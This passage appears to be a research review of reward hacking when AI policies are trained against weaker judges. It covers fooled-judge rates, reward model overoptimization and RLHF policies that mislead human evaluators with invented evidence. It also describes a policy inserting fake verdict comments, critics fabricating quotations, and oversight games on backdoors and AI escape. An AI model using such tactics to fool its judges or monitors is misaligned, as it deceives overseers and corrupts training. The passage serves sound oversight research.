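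Two combinations chosen in advance test whether the gap or the judge's AUC better explains how quickly the judge is fooled. The small policy with the 3-billion-parameter judge has a gap of 2.40, and the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge has a gap of 1.49. If the gap determined the speed, the 3-billion-parameter judge's fooled fraction should have taken at least as long to reach one half. It took about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7-billion-parameter judge, which had the higher AUC (0.87 against 0.84). Another pair of combinations gave the same result, with a smaller difference.

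Over all 12 combinations, a higher judge AUC tended to go with a lower fooled fraction late in training (rank correlation −0.69, 95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the gap was weaker, at −0.30, and could be zero. But the difference between the two correlations could also be zero, so the full set isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The gap is the judge's rescaled AUC minus a number fixed for each policy, so with only two policies, the two measures mostly rise and fall together.

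The experiment also provides little evidence about judges much weaker than the policy, where a gap should matter most. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and it solved almost as many problems as the policy (58.5% against 61%). The larger policy fooled this judge about as thoroughly as it fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, and took at least as long to do so.

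Even here, a judge's size only loosely predicts its skill. Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool. But among the judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the late fooled fraction was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge did no better than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. AUC, which can be measured without reinforcement learning, correctly ranked the three large judges by late fooled fraction.

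### Why live judging finds more mistakes

Tao and Li's small labelers also made many mistakes, but the policies trained on their labels still improved. One reason is that those labelers judged only a fixed set of replies, so each mistake entered the data once. In reinforcement learning, a wrong answer that earns a high score becomes more likely, so the judge scores more answers like it and repeats the mistake.

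Suppose that the judge accepts 5% of a policy's wrong answers, and that each update multiplies the odds that a wrong answer is of the kind the judge accepts by 1.5 (the figures are invented). After ten updates, those odds have risen from 1 to 19 to about 3 to 1, so the judge now accepts about 75% of the wrong answers, even though the judge hasn't changed. Label agreement measured before training would have reflected the 5% rate but couldn't have been used to predict the increase.

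GRPO makes this worse on hard problems. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, the algorithm still makes the highest-scoring ones more likely, so the policy learns to produce the most convincing wrong answers. Reward variance speeds up learning but doesn't prevent this, because a judge can score convincing mistakes far above clumsy ones.

The training algorithm matters less than whether the judge sees new answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) also used DPO, but with new pairs of answers in each round. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy answered GSM8K problems, judged its own answers, and was trained to prefer those it had accepted over those it had rejected. Its output format left little room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

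How far a judge can overstate a policy's accuracy depends on how often the policy is wrong. If the accuracy is $a$, the judge accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $m$ of correct ones, then

$$\text{acceptance}-a=(1-a)\,f-a\,m\;\le\;1-a$$

A judge can overstate a policy's accuracy by up to 80 points if the policy is right 20% of the time, but by no more than 16 if it is right 84% of the time. When Zhou let the same policy reason and its accuracy rose to 84%, the overstatement was only 9 points. There was no overstatement on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4o's labels had clearly beaten the size rule, but the policy was already truthful 89% of the time on that test. A judge's weakness is most dangerous on the problems the policy hasn't learned yet, which are also the reason for training it.

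### Reward model size and overoptimization

OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured the effect of reward model size years earlier in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 pairs of answers it had labeled. They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold reward.

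The gold reward first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. The curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the gold reward is $\beta d$. When a developer instead picks the best of $n$ finished answers, $d$ replaces $\log d$ in the formula.

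Larger reward models had nearly the same $\alpha$ as smaller ones but a lower $\beta$. The table shows the effect of a lower $\beta$ using two invented reward models with $\alpha=1$.

| Distance from the start, $d$ | Gold reward, small model ($\beta=0.5$) | Gold reward, larger model ($\beta=0.4$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| 4.5 | 1.12 | 1.79 |
| 7.4 | 0.00 | 1.48 |

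A short run would show no difference between the two reward models, but in a longer run the small model's gain would disappear entirely while most of the larger model's gain would remain. As in the experiments by Razin and colleagues, the better source of rewards may give better results only in a long run.

A reward model's robustness didn't depend only on its size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on new comparisons resist exploitation equally well, whatever their size. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller one but didn't overoptimize more. This is further evidence against the idea that the size gap between policy and reward model determines how quickly overoptimization happens, although Gao and colleagues compared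 only two policy sizes.

Later research found the same rise and fall in quality without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fit the results of DPO and related methods well, with quality measured by GPT-4's verdicts. Policies with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length. Training on fixed pairs thus keeps a labeler's mistakes from multiplying, but a policy can still learn too much from the mistakes already in those pairs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original research found no explicit law for the amount of preference data.

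The accuracy of Wang's policies mostly stayed flat or fell from the start, rather than rising first, because the judges' mistakes were easy to find. For short stories, where nobody can check an answer, Wang cites Raychev and colleagues' finding that the size of a live judge mattered more than the size of the policy.

### Mistakes that also fool larger judges

A developer might hope to catch these mistakes by having a bigger judge check the answers afterwards. Zhou gave the 4-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers to judges that were not used in its training.

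| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion (the policy's own model) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| All three families must agree | 44% | 55% |

Training against one judge had made the mistakes more convincing to all the judges. Larger Qwen judges accepted fewer of the mistakes, but still accepted most of them. Wang found less transfer between judges. Mistakes that fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, and mistakes that fooled the larger Qwen judges only partly fooled the Llama judge.

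Changing the judge's procedure helped far more than increasing its size. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's answer, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. A prompt that only told it to recompute the solution left the rate at 71.9%, because the policy's visible answer influenced the calculation. Using the stricter procedure as the training reward kept the false positive rate at zero.

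This works because a judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false positive rate can't exceed its error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. The method therefore needs a judge that can do the task. A judge that solves only 30% of the problems could have a false positive rate as high as 70%, and it would also reject every correct answer to a problem it got wrong. In this experiment the judge had a large advantage over the policy, which had to answer with little reasoning.

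### People as the judges

People make similar mistakes when they have too little time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to check a program, which they could run on their own tests.

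For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

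| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The policies' actual correctness barely changed. In the reading task, the trained policy invented more believable evidence, such as statistics that aren't in the passage, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In the programming task, the programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly more time on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become careless.

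Policies trained on true correctness instead became more accurate and misled people far less, so the problem was the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself. The reward models and the evaluators shared the same weaknesses, which let the policies fool people whose verdicts they had never trained on. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the evaluators' skill, but their results show that a judge's capability depends on its time and information as well as its intelligence.

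### Policies that overtake their judge

In OpenAI's experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, weak supervisors labeled a fixed dataset, so they never had to judge answers that a stronger model had learned to write for them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this harder case in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge itself solved 66.7% of the test problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

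| Source of the reward | Best accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge that also reads a critic's objections | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

Training with the weak judge could make a policy better than the judge, at least for a while. Then the policy's accuracy fell while the judge's scores kept rising. The policy had learned to insert comments that looked like the judge's own verdict, and about 90% of its answers contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Without reference answers, a developer couldn't have known when to stop training, so the decline after the peak is a more serious problem than the five points lost at the peak.

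Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, and the policy then fooled it sooner. The judge's capability therefore mattered, but this result doesn't distinguish between Wang's two explanations, because weakening a judge lowers both its absolute skill and its skill relative to the policy. Asking the judge to compare two solutions instead of scoring one also led to faster hacking, so the pairwise format of most preference labels doesn't protect against it.

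A wider comparison suggests that the answer depends on the task. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which a guard tries to catch or resist an adversary. They gave every model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo is the chess rating system, in which a guard rated $E_G$ beats an adversary rated $E_H$ with probability

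$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

A guard rated 400 points below its adversary wins one game in eleven. The researchers then fitted each rating as a function of the model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They used these fits to estimate how often oversight succeeds when the adversary is 400 points ahead in general ability and oversight can proceed in steps through models of intermediate strength.

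| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the traitor in a group (the party game Mafia) | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks at random is right half the time. In the debates on TruthfulQA questions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. This fits the view that accuracy depends on the judge's own skill. With backdoors, extra ability helped the adversary more than the guard, mostly because stronger models more often wrote working backdoors. Engels and colleagues only prompted the adversaries to cheat, and training them against a guard could have changed these results.

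### References, tools and critics

A reference answer removes most of the need for a capable judge. A judge given the correct total, 41, can reject an answer of 31 pictures by comparing the two numbers, which a few lines of code can do. A detailed rubric also removes some of the need. Access to source material helps too. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested four judges, from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro, on nine sets of questions. On questions about an article, every judge did best when it could read the article itself. Even the weakest judge did better this way than when it was given stronger models' arguments about the text.

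References work only when someone already knows the answer. Tools can reliably show whether a program passes a test, but the evaluators in the programming experiment, who could run programs, still accepted more wrong ones after training because they had too few tests. Zhou's code judges read programs without running them and approved many that were tidy but wrong.

For tasks without a reference answer, researchers have tried having stronger models help the judge. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who consulted an unreliable chatbot did better than either the chatbot or the people alone. In debate, two models argue for opposite sides, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The 2024 experiments at Google DeepMind compared this with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.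 Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. But compared with judges answering on their own, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't read. On the other text questions, the gain was small or absent, and Gemma 7B did worse with a debate than without one.

Those experiments used prompted models, but training the debaters may matter more. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that such training makes judges more accurate. In the 2026 experiment, the policy learned both to solve problems and to criticize solutions. If the judge gave a solution a reward of $r$, the critic received $1-r$. The critic's objections closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and reference answers, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. With the weakened judge,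 letting the policy reply to the critic raised accuracy almost to the level of the normal judge with a critic, so help from a strong model can make up for some of a judge's weakness.

A critic can't replace all of the judge's ability, because the judge still has to recognize a good objection. A critic trained on true answers learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. Critics also exploited the judge. Without a word limit, they won nearly every debate by writing at length, and against the weakened judge they invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports a similar problem in a related kind of debate, where trained models settled on strategies that exploited the weaknesses of the model assessing their claims.

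*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps. The study paired strong models with weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles, without any training. In three of five pairings, debate improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. Where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the objections without checking them. A single critique provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

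A more capable judge may only delay reward hacking. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong enough optimization will exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. Their evidence comes from one policy and one judge, on mathematics problems with known answers. For tasks without known answers, they suggest measuring success with a more powerful judge that is not used in training.
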